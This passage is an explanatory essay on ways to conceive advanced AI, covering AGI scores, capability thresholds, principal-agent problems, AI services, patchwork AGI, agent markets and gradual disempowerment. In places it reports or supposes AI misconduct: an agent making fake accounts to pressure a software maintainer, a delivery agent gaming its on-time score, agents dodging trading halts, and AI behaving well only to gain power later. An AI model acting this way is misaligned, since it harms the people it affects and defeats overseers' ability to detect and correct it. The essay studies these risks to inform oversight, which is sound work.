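| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding the scores into a total lets strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. A system could score 90 and still forget everything it learned when a session ended. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that such a system would be generally intelligent. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them would give GPT-5 zero, so the total can depend as much on the formula as on the model's abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues accept the objection and recommend publishing the ten scores along with the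 total. They also warn that developers can disguise a weakness, for instance by loading all of a project's files at the start of every session for a model that can't remember them.

### Where GPT-6 Astra falls

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era". Neither gave a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which collects Astra's results.

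Astra is far beyond Competent in mathematics on the levels that Morris and colleagues proposed. It solved 97.6% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level questions that most mathematicians could not answer. It also completed 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. That score is harder to place because the levels depend on how many skilled people a system outperforms, which can't be determined from the score unless skilled people have tried the same tasks.

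Learning is the hardest ability to judge. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. It scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to a test, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, which runs the test, cautions that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. What Astra learns is also lost when the run ends, as the consultancy Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* points out, whereas an office worker who mastered a new program would still know it the next day.

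It is therefore reasonable to rate Astra Competent at work it can finish in one session at a computer. Emerging fits better for work that depends on months of accumulated experience. Morris and colleagues require Competent performance on "most" cognitive tasks, but there is no agreed list of tasks to count. Forrester also calls Astra "competent", but its own scale uses the word for a system that works within one field under close supervision. A system that stored no lasting memories could not get above 90 on the score that Hendrycks and colleagues use.

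It can even be unclear which system deserves the credit. In the same month, OpenAI disclosed a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form a computer could check and verified it.

The gaps may become harder to describe as models improve. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asks whether AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. For Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, he answers "almost". The model still falls well behind people in important ways on many tasks, but its shortcomings are no longer simple errors that a user could easily list.

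### Whether AGI is a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor think such debates have little practical importance. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they contrast AGI with the first atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the bomb had worked, and it affected the war almost immediately. They expect AGI's arrival to be open to doubt, and its economic effects to depend on decades of adoption and complementary innovation. A company's announcement that it had built AGI would therefore give businesses and governments no reason to change their plans.

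Some argue that every way of defining AGI fails. OpenAI's 2018 definition requires systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but whether AI can do a job depends on society as well as on the AI. However capable a system is, it can't do everything a medical researcher does unless people allow it to run experiments on patients. A definition based on test scores encourages developers to train for the tests. If the definition requires human-like understanding, it is hard to check whether a system has it, and AI may transform the economy without such understanding. They conclude that people will be able to recognise AGI only in retrospect.

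This is persuasive about the economy but less so about attackers, who, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, don't have to reorganise before they gain from AI. A model that could break into hospital computers would matter on the day of its release. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that recursive self-improvement could cause sudden changes and that society needs early warning of it. But they argue that definitions of AGI don't capture this, because AGI could arrive long before or long after it. That is a good reason to watch for particular abilities instead of for AGI.

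The objection seems to apply even more strongly to transformative AI, since Karnofsky's first definition refers only to effects. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that if steam power had been enough to cause an industrial revolution, the Roman Empire would have had one. A Roman who examined an early steam device could not have told whether it was transformative, because that depended on coal, metalworking and markets that did not yet exist.

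Open Philanthropy's partial answer is that an effect can be "locked in" long before it happens. The industrial revolution's eventual impact may have been close to certain by 1810, although most of it was still to come. This explains why acting early could be worthwhile, but an observer in 1810 would have struggled to know that the impact was locked in. Karnofsky's second definition helps more, because it depends partly on what AI is capable of. Even so, it may be impossible to find out whether AI could do most jobs without trying it on them.

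The concept of transformative AI is therefore poorly suited to recognising when such AI has arrived, but planners can still use it. Engineers decide how high to build a flood wall by estimating how bad a flood could be and how likely it is, without knowing which storm will cause it. Karnofsky used the concept in this way when he put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more and thought that enough to justify making its risks a priority.

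### Capability thresholds

A *capability threshold* is a specified ability that a developer can test for before releasing a system. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. The table gives four of them and adds what would still have to happen before each had its main effect.

| Threshold | What the AI can do | What must still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberwarfare AI | Plan and carry out complex attacks on power grids or banks | Someone uses it, and the defences fail |
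| Recursive AI | Do all the research needed to build markedly better AI | A laboratory gives it enough computing power |
| Self-Sustaining AI | Run indefinitely, acquire resources and defend itself | It gets access to machines that people don't control |
| Replacement AI | Do almost all work, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people | Millions of firms adopt it, and laws allow them to |

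A test predicts an effect best when little has to happen between the test result and the effect. A good result on a hacking test is a serious warning, because one criminal group could use that ability within days, but doing well on an accountancy exam is a much weaker guide to how many accountants will have jobs in ten years. Capability thresholds therefore suit sudden dangers better than slow economic change, for which adoption figures are more useful.

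Tests can also miss an ability. A developer who tried Astra only with the standard harness would have recorded 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 and might have missed what a customer could achieve with better software. For this reason, Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its tools. They consider existing tests inadequate for attention, learning and social understanding, and say researchers have not yet shown how scores on their ten abilities relate to performance in real work.

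A threshold can lose its meaning even if the measurement is accurate. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* calls this "governance misspecification", and gives the example of American export controls on fast computers in the 1990s. The initial limit, 195 million operations a second, was a proxy for computers that could help an adversary. As computers improved, officials had to update the limit six times within a decade, and the controls still became less effective. A fixed score on an AI test could go out of date in the same way.

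### How large the change is and who can steer it

A useful intermediate concept should help people predict something that both analogies miss, apply to things they can observe, and change a decision. The concept of transformative AI does fairly well on the first test because it leads people to consider narrow systems with enormous effects. People who expect a technology with many uses, like electricity, or a broadly capable agent, like a rival species, might overlook a surveillance system whose only use is to keep a dictator in power. The concept would also change what a security ministry monitored. But it is hard to apply to things people can observe, and levels, scores and thresholds are strongest on that test.

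None of these measures shows whether people would remain in charge. Burnell and colleagues deliberately leave out a system's *propensities*, such as its willingness to take risks and how well its values match human ones. The kind of test Hendrycks and colleagues use does not measure autonomous action, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). A system that only answers questions and one that is planning to escape could therefore both score 100. Similarly, AI could be radically transformative whether a country's voters still chose its laws or had lost all influence.

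Practical irreversibility can occur without a loss of control. No government could now abolish electricity without causing a catastrophe, yet governments still decide where to build power stations and what fuel they burn.

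## AI as an institution, like a corporation, bureaucracy or market

Several writers compare AI with an institution instead of with a species or electricity, because people have long had to control armies, companies and government departments, which can all do things that no single person could. The comparison addresses whether people will stay in charge of AI, which test scores and economic effects do not show.

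### Tools, systems and agents

In a 2022 chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Dafoe looks at AI in three ways. It is a general-purpose technology, an information technology like writing or the telegraph, and an *intelligence technology*, meaning an innovation that makes some person or group better at cognitive tasks. Intelligence technologies are much older than computers, and Dafoe arranges them on a range:

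- *Tools*, such as an abacus or a dictionary, do one narrow job and need a user.
- *Systems*, such as markets, peer review in science and the law, are more general and keep working without any one person directing them.
- *Agents*, such as an army's general staff, a monarch's chief adviser or a corporation, pursue goals in a fairly coherent way.

Dafoe considers this view of AI the least developed in the research literature. Economists have a theory of general-purpose technologies, but few scholars have studied the abacus, the stock market and the general staff as one class. He nevertheless thinks this view may reveal AI's most important effects. Better ways of organising intelligence helped create the modern state, and armies and economies have often needed them to survive. Social order also depends on keeping organised intelligence under control, which Dafoe expects to become harder as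 organisations add AI.

Control of an institution can fail with or without deception. A market misallocates resources when prices leave out the harm from pollution, and a tax can correct the prices. A corporation's managers may mislead its owners, who then need audits and penalties. People who think of AI as electricity tend to worry about failures like pollution, while people who think of it as a species worry about deception.

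### Enron and the principal-agent problem

Economists call someone who delegates a task the *principal* and whoever carries it out the *agent*. A principal-agent problem arises when the agent knows more than the principal and has different aims. Dafoe's examples include American presidents' struggles with their generals and the scandal at the energy company Enron.

Enron's shareholders were the principals and its managers were the agents. The shareholders could not watch the managers at work, so the company paid the managers partly in share options, which gain value when the share price rises. This should have given both sides the same aim. But the share price depended on the profits Enron reported, and the managers controlled the reports. They moved debts into partnerships that the company's accounts left out. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the accounts and approved them, while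 also earning large consulting fees from Enron. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001.

An agent who cares only about money will report honestly if

p × L > G

where G is the gain from cheating, p is the chance of getting caught and L is the loss if that happens. A manager who could gain $10 million, and would lose $50 million if caught, will cheat unless the chance of detection is above 20%. Auditors and whistleblowers raise p, courts raise L, and well-designed pay lowers G. At Enron the options raised G, and Andersen's fees gave it a reason to look less closely, which lowered p.

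Suppose a wholesaler has an AI agent run its deliveries and judges it by the share that arrive on time. The agent can raise that share by planning better routes or by promising customers later dates. If it promises later dates, the score may reach 99% while customers wait longer than before. Training that rewards high scores can produce this behaviour even if the agent isn't greedy.

Unlike Enron's shareholders, the wholesaler can test the agent beforehand on a thousand invented orders and record everything it does. But penalties are much less effective against software, which has no savings, career or freedom to lose. The threat of replacement would deter only an agent that cared about keeping its job, and such an agent would also have a reason to resist replacement. Controlling AI agents therefore depends mainly on detecting misconduct.

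### When the agent is also more intelligent

Detection becomes harder if the agent is more intelligent than its principal. Dafoe points out that the principal may not know what to ask or where to look, and may lack the concepts to understand the problem. Enron's shareholders lacked only information. Once investigators had the documents, accountants could explain the scheme to a jury. But a principal might read a superintelligent agent's entire plan and still not foresee its effects.

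In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see from reasoning that they could not follow even if they saw all of it. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, although its developer kept its workings secret. COMPAS was a simple statistical model, so disclosure would have let people follow its reasoning, but it would not help with reasoning beyond human understanding.

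Rost's most useful argument is that checks that normally back one another up can fail together when overseers do not understand the work. A central bank publishes its reasoning, its leaders answer legislators' questions, and politicians can replace them. If the published reasons are vague, legislators can still see whether inflation is on target. Suppose each of these three checks misses a serious fault one time in ten. If the misses are independent, all three checks fail together only one time in a thousand. But if every miss happens because overseers do not understand the work, all three fail together one time in ten, as often as a single check fails.

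Rost applies this reasoning to an imagined superintelligence with limited authority over governments, and assumes that it at least tries to do its job. He thinks better institutional design might solve two of the problems he finds, which are that everything would depend on a single system and that its powers would tend to grow, because each success would give legislatures a good reason to hand it another task. He thinks the other two would require new political theory to explain how the system could justify decisions that citizens cannot understand, and how citizens could be free under a power they could not effectively contest, even if it never abused that power.

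Rost defines the system as far more capable than any human institution, so it is hardly surprising that human oversight fails. He replies that real institutions get mixed results on his criteria, and central banks largely satisfy the one he applies to them. Oversight is also more likely to work when people can check the results. The wholesaler can ask customers how long they waited, even if it doesn't understand how the agent plans routes. A thirty-year economic plan is much harder to judge, because nobody can see what would have happened without it and the planner can influence the statistics. Rost suggests restricting such a system to areas where people can assess outcomes.

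### Supervising AI like a junior official

*Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (Danzig, 2022) goes beyond comparing the three and classes them all as artificial intelligences. Each handles more information than a person could by reducing it to a narrow format, such as digits, entries on official forms or prices, and then finding patterns. This makes them powerful, but they miss whatever the format leaves out. For example, a benefits office can process a million claims using a form that has no box for one claimant's unusual circumstances.

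Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, wrote that machine intelligence finds correlations without forming concepts or understanding causes. This part has aged badly, because language models have now solved important open problems in mathematics, which is hard to do without concepts.

Danzig's advice on supervision does not depend on that claim. Engineers usually test a machine, certify it and put it into service. He would treat AI more like a junior official, who starts on probation, has regular audits, and gains or loses responsibilities according to performance.

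Giving an AI more power as it builds a good record is sensible, but that record is weaker evidence than an official's. After a developer updates a model, part of its record comes from a version no longer in use. Promoting a model may also give more power to 100,000 copies with the same fault, instead of to one clerk. An organisation could restart probation after each update and extend new powers to a few copies at a time. Neither step would expose an agent that behaved well only to gain power later.

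Danzig also warns that governments have little time to learn how to oversee AI. They developed their methods of supervising soldiers and officials over decades or centuries, and they often regulated markets only after a disaster, as when the United States created the Securities and Exchange Commission after the crash of 1929. AI is spreading much faster, so he recommends spending more on training the lawyers, auditors and economists who will oversee it. He adds that even a superintelligence would know nothing without data, so people who worry about the power of AGI should pay as much attention to the information it can obtain as to the machine.

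### When a group counts as an agent

Markets and corporations both process information, but only corporations seem to make decisions. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose 2011 work on group agency Dafoe cites, offer a way to tell the difference. They define an agent as something that represents how things are, has motivations about how they should be, and can act when the two do not match. A simple robot that sets fallen cylinders upright would qualify, so agency in this sense does not require consciousness.

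A group must also keep its views reasonably consistent, and majority voting cannot guarantee this. Suppose three directors agree that their company should buy an AI system if and only if it is both safe and affordable.

| | Is it safe? | Is it affordable? | Should the company buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
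| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If a company's three directors agree to buy a system if it is both safe and affordable, and not otherwise, their votes can conflict. Most may think it is safe and most may think it is affordable, while most oppose buying it. The company needs a procedure to avoid contradicting itself. If the directors vote only on safety and cost and accept whatever follows, the company will buy the system although two of the three oppose the purchase, so its decision is more than a count of their opinions on whether to buy. List and Pettit conclude that an organised group can be an agent in its own right, even though it consists entirely of people. A market is not an agent, because it has no shared goal and no procedure for making its participants' views consistent.

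By this account, an AI system that revises a program until it passes its tests is an agent. This standard is low, so meeting it does not show that a system has the large-scale goals on which the second species argument depends. Many copies of a model would form a single group agent only if something kept their plans consistent. Nothing did this for the copies of Claude that discarded one another's work on Bun until Sumner changed their instructions.

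### Large models as social technologies

Some writers accept the comparison with markets and bureaucracies but deny that large models are agents. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans, 2025), an article in *Science*, describes such models as a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated. In its example, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, whose letters helped to train it. Prices work in a similar way, since a baker can learn from the price of wheat that it is scarce without hearing about every failed harvest.

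Such summaries always leave something out. Before 2008, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building. Large models are most accurate about what is common in their training data and least accurate about what is rare, so relying on them could make culture more uniform. People could also use them to combine perspectives that are rarely brought together. Farrell and colleagues expect these effects to differ from those of steam or electricity, which did not summarise human knowledge.

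They think people mistake models for agents partly because people are used to making sense of complicated things through stories about characters. In his newsletter, Programmable Mutter, Farrell quotes Shalizi, who describes markets and bureaucracies as having an "implacable drive" to expand but nothing that deserves to be called a purpose. On this view, AI could take over more and more of human life without wanting to.

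A later essay, *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026), disputes the idea that AI could replace bureaucracy by carrying out leaders' orders more faithfully. Officials also have to choose between goals that have no common measure. For example, the Work Projects Administration, an American New Deal jobs agency, had to weigh stimulating the economy against immediate help for the unemployed. No calculation can determine how much of one to give up for the other, so a system that calculates better does not remove the political choice.

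The essay also shows how a simplification can shift power. In nineteenth-century Chicago, standard grades let merchants trade grain without inspecting every load. The owners of grain elevators then mixed poorer grain with just enough good grain to sell the mixture at a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how a technical-looking system was taking their money. People classified by an AI system may have the same difficulty.

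This account is stronger on how AI will affect institutions than on whether AI can be an agent. *AI as Social Technology* calls it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. But the *Science* article concedes that future AI systems might be more like agents, and developers have since used large models to build systems that pursue a goal over many steps. One such system made fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer. A model on its own may be a summary of human writing, just as a company's rulebook is only a document, but an organisation that follows the rulebook can be an agent. So List and Pettit's test has to be applied to the whole system, including its tools and instructions.

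### A fourth actor in society

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that some AI systems already form a fourth societal actor, alongside people, the state and enterprises. The title refers to the proverbial gorilla that sits wherever it wants, not to Russell's gorillas, whose survival depends on humans. They count a system as an actor if others must plan around it, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it. A bank's fraud detector that freezes customers' accounts could qualify, but a market could not because nobody can trace a particular decision to it.

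They insist that this claim is about function, not personhood. Governments regulate companies without believing that companies have minds, and could treat AI the same way. They distinguish five kinds of power to show where AI might upset the balance among the four actors.

| Power | What it involves | How AI might exercise it |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Allocating money, labour and other resources | Buying supplies for a firm |
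| Epistemic | Controlling data and what counts as fact | Producing the estimates that officials rely on |
| Narrative | Shaping how people interpret facts | Choosing which news stories spread |
| Authoritative | Making decisions that people accept as legitimate | Giving a diagnosis to which doctors defer |
| Physical | Using force or controlling movement and access | Operating robots or infrastructure |

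Their proposed checks and balances follow James Madison, who helped design the American constitution. To spread power out, communities could refuse an AI system, public and open-source models would compete with private ones, people could override AI in high-stakes decisions, and an AI's authority would expire unless someone renewed it. Other checks would be centralised. Organisations that deploy AI would owe duties to the people it affects, much as directors do to shareholders. Independent bodies could demand evidence, and the law could bar AI from deciding criminal sentences or asylum claims.

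These checks matter because an AI gets its authority from the people who rely on it. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to grade students who could not sit their exams because of the pandemic. The algorithm marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and public anger forced the government to abandon it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues point out that an algorithm, unlike a minister, cannot explain a mistake or promise reform.

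The case also exposes a weakness in their definition. Officials chose the algorithm and withdrew it within days, so calling it an actor adds little and could draw blame away from the officials. Traffic lights arguably meet the definition too, since drivers must plan around them and obey them, and cannot easily avoid them. Most of the proposed checks would be just as useful if AI were only a powerful tool. Calling AI an actor helps more when a system chooses its own steps, because anyone who writes a rule for it has to consider how it might respond.

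### Legal personhood

A legal person can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Companies have this status largely because it is practical. For example, a supplier with an unpaid bill can sue the company instead of tracking down thousands of shareholders. A legislature could give AI systems the same status without deciding whether they are conscious or have moral standing.

Someone could use an AI's legal personhood to avoid liability. Suppose a lender registers its AI as a legal person with $10,000 in the bank, and the AI wrongly causes $5 million of losses. If only the AI is liable, the victims share $10,000 and the lender keeps its profits.

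Legal personhood for AI could obscure human responsibility, especially if the AI's liability replaced its owner's. A law could keep the owner liable as well, but then personhood would do little for victims. Compulsory insurance would compensate them without personhood, and so would strict liability, under which whoever deploys the AI pays even without being at fault.

### Which lessons survive the differences

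Companies consist of people, who can refuse orders, resign or report wrongdoing. Months before Enron collapsed, one of its vice-presidents, Sherron Watkins, warned the chairman about its accounts. Dafoe notes that autonomous weapons could let commanders act without relying on officers who might refuse to shoot civilians. A company whose workers were all obedient AI agents would lose a safeguard against its managers, even if every agent did exactly what the managers intended. The law can preserve some of this safeguard by requiring that any action that could do serious harm be approved by a person who has the power to refuse.

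Companies also act slowly. A board can discuss a merger for months, but an AI agent could place thousands of orders in a morning. Annual audits and expiry dates can still catch a gradual growth of power, but faster harms need automatic limits, such as a spending cap or the rules that halt trading when share prices plunge. Separation of duties works at any speed. The agent that requests a payment should not be able to approve it, and neither should a copy with the same faults.

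A court can dissolve a company. Switching off an AI program is easier if it runs on one known computer, but much harder if its weights are public or a hospital cannot work without it. Regulators faced a similar problem with banks that were too important to close, and after 2008 they required large banks to plan for their own failure. A hospital could likewise plan how to work without its AI and rehearse the plan every year.

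Corporate law helps least with an AI that outthinks people at every task. A corporation's members together know more than any one of them, but people still make its plans and can explain them in court. Constitutional law helps somewhat more, because some of its rules limit what rulers may do however wise they are. People could enforce a ban on AI deciding asylum claims without understanding the AI's reasoning. But they would have to keep the ban even when the AI seemed to judge better than they did, and they would need the means to enforce it.

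In 458 BC the Romans made Cincinnatus dictator to deal with a military crisis, and he resigned after sixteen days. Rost attributes the success of such appointments to a six-month limit, strong social expectations and the consequences a dictator would face for staying on. These all depended on other Romans being able to watch the dictator and act against him. A superintelligence no longer subject to such pressures would return its power only if its own aims led it to, or if people still controlled something it needed.

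## AI as a collection of services and interacting agents

The abilities people associate with AGI might belong to thousands of AI systems working together, much as a city can build bridges and perform heart surgery although few of its residents can do either. Such a group could be harder to monitor than a single agent, because an inspector who examined each system separately could miss what they were able to do together.

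### Services that build other services

The engineer Eric Drexler developed this idea in the most detail in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, and called it Comprehensive AI Services. In a summary of the report that Sotala (2020) quotes, a *service* is an AI system that does a particular task and produces a limited result, within fixed limits on time and resources. A superb translator, for example, might need to know a lot of history, chemistry and psychology, but it takes in one text, produces another and stops. Training it to translate better and more efficiently would leave it less computation for anything else. It could therefore know a great deal about the world without having any plans to change it.

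A translator is not general, however. Drexler gets generality from services that develop other services. His slides for a workshop that year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), give the argument as a short chain, roughly as follows:

1. AI systems come from research and development.
2. AI systems perform tasks, and will be able to perform more and more of the tasks that people do now.
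3. Research and development consists of tasks, so AI can gradually take those over too.
4. AI technology then improves faster, including the AI that does the research.
5. Eventually AI can develop a service for any task that someone wants done.

Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many beds it will need each week. One AI service asks the staff what they want, another suggests designs, others build and test the predictor, and another monitors it in use. If the hospital later needs something new, the same services can build that. The ability to learn any new task comes from this development process rather than from a single mind. AI services can also improve AI in this way without any system rewriting its own program, just as a factory can make better cars every year although no car redesigns itself.

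This challenges the second species argument, because Drexler accepts superhuman ability but doubts that large-scale goals have to come with it. He thinks services would be easier to control, since people could test each part separately and have independently built systems check one another's work. But he does not claim they would be safe. Criminals could use them, companies could sell addictive ones, and anyone could use them to build a dangerous agent. A group of services might also start to behave like an agent even if nobody designed it to, and he sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

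### Why companies built agents anyway

Drexler argued that there would be little reason to build an AGI agent with open-ended goals, because services could do everything useful that it could. One objection is that many customers have open-ended goals themselves. A shopkeeper wants profit, and would hand the whole business to a system that earned more of it without supervision. Approving every step also takes time, so a shopkeeper who insists on it may lose customers to one who doesn't. Drexler answered that the pressure to act without approval is strong for quick tactical decisions, as in trading or combat, but weak for strategic ones, where the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people can judge the advice they get.

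The products of 2026 mostly support the objection. Developers compete to sell agents, and customers want them to work for longer with less help. Researchers have had an AI manage a café, a task with no natural end. An AI that does this for profit is close to the money-maximising agent that Drexler thought would present especially difficult problems. A company that wants a new service today often gives a general model like GPT-6 Astra instructions and tools, whereas Drexler expected developers to build broad systems out of specialised parts, such as separate components for vision and planning.

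Other parts of Drexler's account have held up well. The translation of Bun was a bounded job, and Claude's weights did not change while it worked. At Google DeepMind, AI writes most of the code, but most changes still need a person's help. AI research is gradually being automated, as he predicted, and no single program is rewriting itself in secret. He was much worse at predicting what people would want to buy.

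The checks Drexler hoped for are also weaker in practice. The reviewers on Bun were copies of the model whose work they reviewed. They caught serious errors, but they might all have missed an error that the model tends to overlook. A bounded task does not guarantee acceptable methods either. Claude Mythos 5 was only taking a test when it made fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer. The translator in Drexler's example is safe partly because it can only produce text, so safety depends on what a system can access as well as what it is asked to do.

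### The ecology perspective

Allan Dafoe's ecology perspective, from his 2020 essay, treats AI as a diverse, worldwide population of systems, some like agents and others more like services or corporations. Alone or together with people, these systems might outperform humans at strategically important tasks. Dafoe counted Drexler's services as one version of this. Another is the world of *The Age of Em*, a book by the economist Robin Hanson in which machine minds multiply until they earn barely enough to keep running. Biological humans lose their place in that economy without a superintelligence ever taking over.

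This perspective also draws attention to how the systems compete. Dafoe worried about what he called *value erosion*. If protecting something people care about, such as privacy, puts a company or country at a disadvantage, competition pushes everyone to give it up, even if they all regret it. This could happen even if no AI were more intelligent than a person.

An ecology can include almost anything, so the word doesn't help predict whether AI will resemble Drexler's obedient services or Hanson's struggling machine minds. The two would require very different laws. Researchers at Google DeepMind have since made more specific proposals.

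### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Distributional AGI Safety* that general ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They call this *patchwork AGI* and describe it as a "state of affairs" rather than an entity. In their example, a coordinating agent has to produce a report on a company's finances, which no agent in the group could do alone. The coordinator sends one agent to find the company's filings, another to extract the figures, and a third to write and run code that analyses the trends, and then combines the results.

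Dividing work among agents like this can save money. Suppose a firm has 1,000 tasks a day. The best model could do them all for $1 each, while a small specialised model could do 900 of them for 5 cents each. Sending each task to the cheapest model that can handle it would cost $145 a day instead of $1,000. Shared technical standards, such as Google's Agent2Agent protocol, make it easier for agents built by different companies to work together. If hiring another agent became almost free, the network could grow quickly. A better coordinator could also suddenly make the whole network more capable, even if no other agent improved.

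But each delegated step also adds a chance of error. If each of four agents does its part correctly 95% of the time and nobody checks, the report will be right about 81% of the time. With twenty such steps, it would be right about 36% of the time. So a network needs reliable agents or good checking to complete long tasks, however many skills its agents have between them.

A patchwork AGI would emerge without a launch announcement, so Tomašev and colleagues recommend tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents routinely solve but their members can't solve alone, and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. Some members might be people. A network could hire a surgeon or an electrician for one narrow job while still setting the goals and coordinating the work, so human involvement alone would not show that humans were in charge.

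Individual models have improved so much that a patchwork now looks less likely to come first. The paper reported in December 2025 that most models failed at software tasks that take a person more than about three hours. By late 2026, models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Two OpenAI models shared the work on the Navier–Stokes proof, but one of them did the hardest part. Even AGIs that could each work alone would trade and cooperate, so many of the same safeguards would still be useful.

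### Markets for AI agents

Much the same team had already written about AI agents that buy and sell. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) classify such economies by whether they were designed or grew unplanned, and by how *permeable* they are, meaning how easily events inside them affect the ordinary economy and the reverse. They think the world is heading for an unplanned and very permeable one, with AI agents joining the existing economy. As a warning, they cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in American share prices. Insulating the agent economy from the ordinary one would take cooperation, because no single company can decide how permeable it will be.

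In a 2025 experiment on how agents behave in a market, Microsoft researchers built a simulated one, Magentic Marketplace, in which 100 agents acted for customers and 300 for businesses such as restaurants. Each customer's agent received a request, searched for businesses, messaged them and paid for the offer it chose. The researchers measured what the purchases were worth to the customers, minus the price. The best models came close to the ideal result, but only when the search worked perfectly. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a better offer.

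In a real market, that habit would reward businesses for replying faster rather than for cooking better food. Newer models may shop more carefully, but the result shows how a market of agents could serve people badly even if every agent tried to help its user and nobody cheated.

Agents will also differ in quality, and Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that people with more capable agents get better deals. As a remedy, they propose auctions, based on an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which each person's agent starts with the same amount of a special currency. Suppose two travellers want the last room in a hotel by the beach, and each has 100 credits. The one who cares more about the beach might bid 60 and get the room, while the other keeps more credits for something else. The result is fair in Dworkin's sense if neither would prefer what the other ended up with, including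 the unspent credits. However, a better agent would still bid more skilfully, and people who did not use agents would be left out.

*Distributional AGI Safety* recommends four layers of protection for such markets.

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Make harmful behaviour difficult or expensive | An identity tied to each agent's legal owner; deposits that agents lose if they misbehave; automatic halts when activity surges |
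| Safety of each agent | Keep unreliable agents out | Tests of resistance to manipulation; a dependable off switch |
| Monitoring | Notice group behaviour that nobody foresaw | Searches for collusion; trained human overseers |
| Regulation | Hold people responsible from outside the market | Liability rules; insurance; limits on how much computing power one group controls |

Several of these safeguards would have to work even if intelligent agents tried to evade them. If agents knew that 10,000 transactions a minute would trigger a halt, they could stop at 9,999, so Tomašev and colleagues want some thresholds to be secret and to change. They also worry that safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, so agents that skip the checks would win business unless customers paid extra for certified ones. Human approval of important actions might fail if agents produced more requests than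 people could read.

They argue that a market could be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can observe transactions more easily than thoughts. This is plausible for fraud or a sudden surge in trading, but observing transactions helps less when the trouble comes from millions of them that each look reasonable. The market would also need some central authority to issue identities and order halts, and a company, a government or the agents themselves might capture that authority. Many of these safeguards do not yet exist in finished form, so nobody knows how well they would work together.

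### Losing influence without a takeover

People could lose control even if every agent in such a market was honest. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen through ordinary decisions to use AI because it works better. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well, though far from perfectly.
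2. They do so partly because people steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't function without human work and thought.
3. As AI becomes better and cheaper than people, competition pushes companies and governments to rely on it instead.
4. Institutions then have less reason to serve people, and people have fewer ways to make them do so.
5. Losing influence over one institution makes it harder to keep influence over the others.
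6. In the end, people may be permanently unable to command resources or affect what happens, and might not even be able to secure what they need to live.

Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Companies therefore depend on people both to make things and to buy them. If AI did the work and nobody replaced the lost wages, companies would turn to customers who still had money, including other companies that wanted land and energy for AI. People might then be unable to afford necessities even if the economy were very rich. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before AI can do every task. If that is right, rising wages would not show that workers' incomes were safe.

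Governments have also relied on their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which is partly why they paid for schools and extended the vote. States that live on oil revenue tend to be less answerable to their citizens, and AI could put many more governments in that position. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, of which $80 billion comes from taxes on wages and on what workers buy. A month-long general strike that stopped this revenue would cost the government about $6.7 billion. If AI companies later supplied $95 billion of the total, the same strike would cost it only about $0.4 billion. The government would then have much less reason to negotiate, even if the workers were just as angry and united.

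Culture has had a similar safeguard, because ideas that ruined the communities that adopted them tended to disappear with them. If AI systems could create ideas and pass them to one another, a belief that was terrible for people could keep spreading.

Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. For example, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income is a natural response to lost wages, but people would then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer relied on their taxes.

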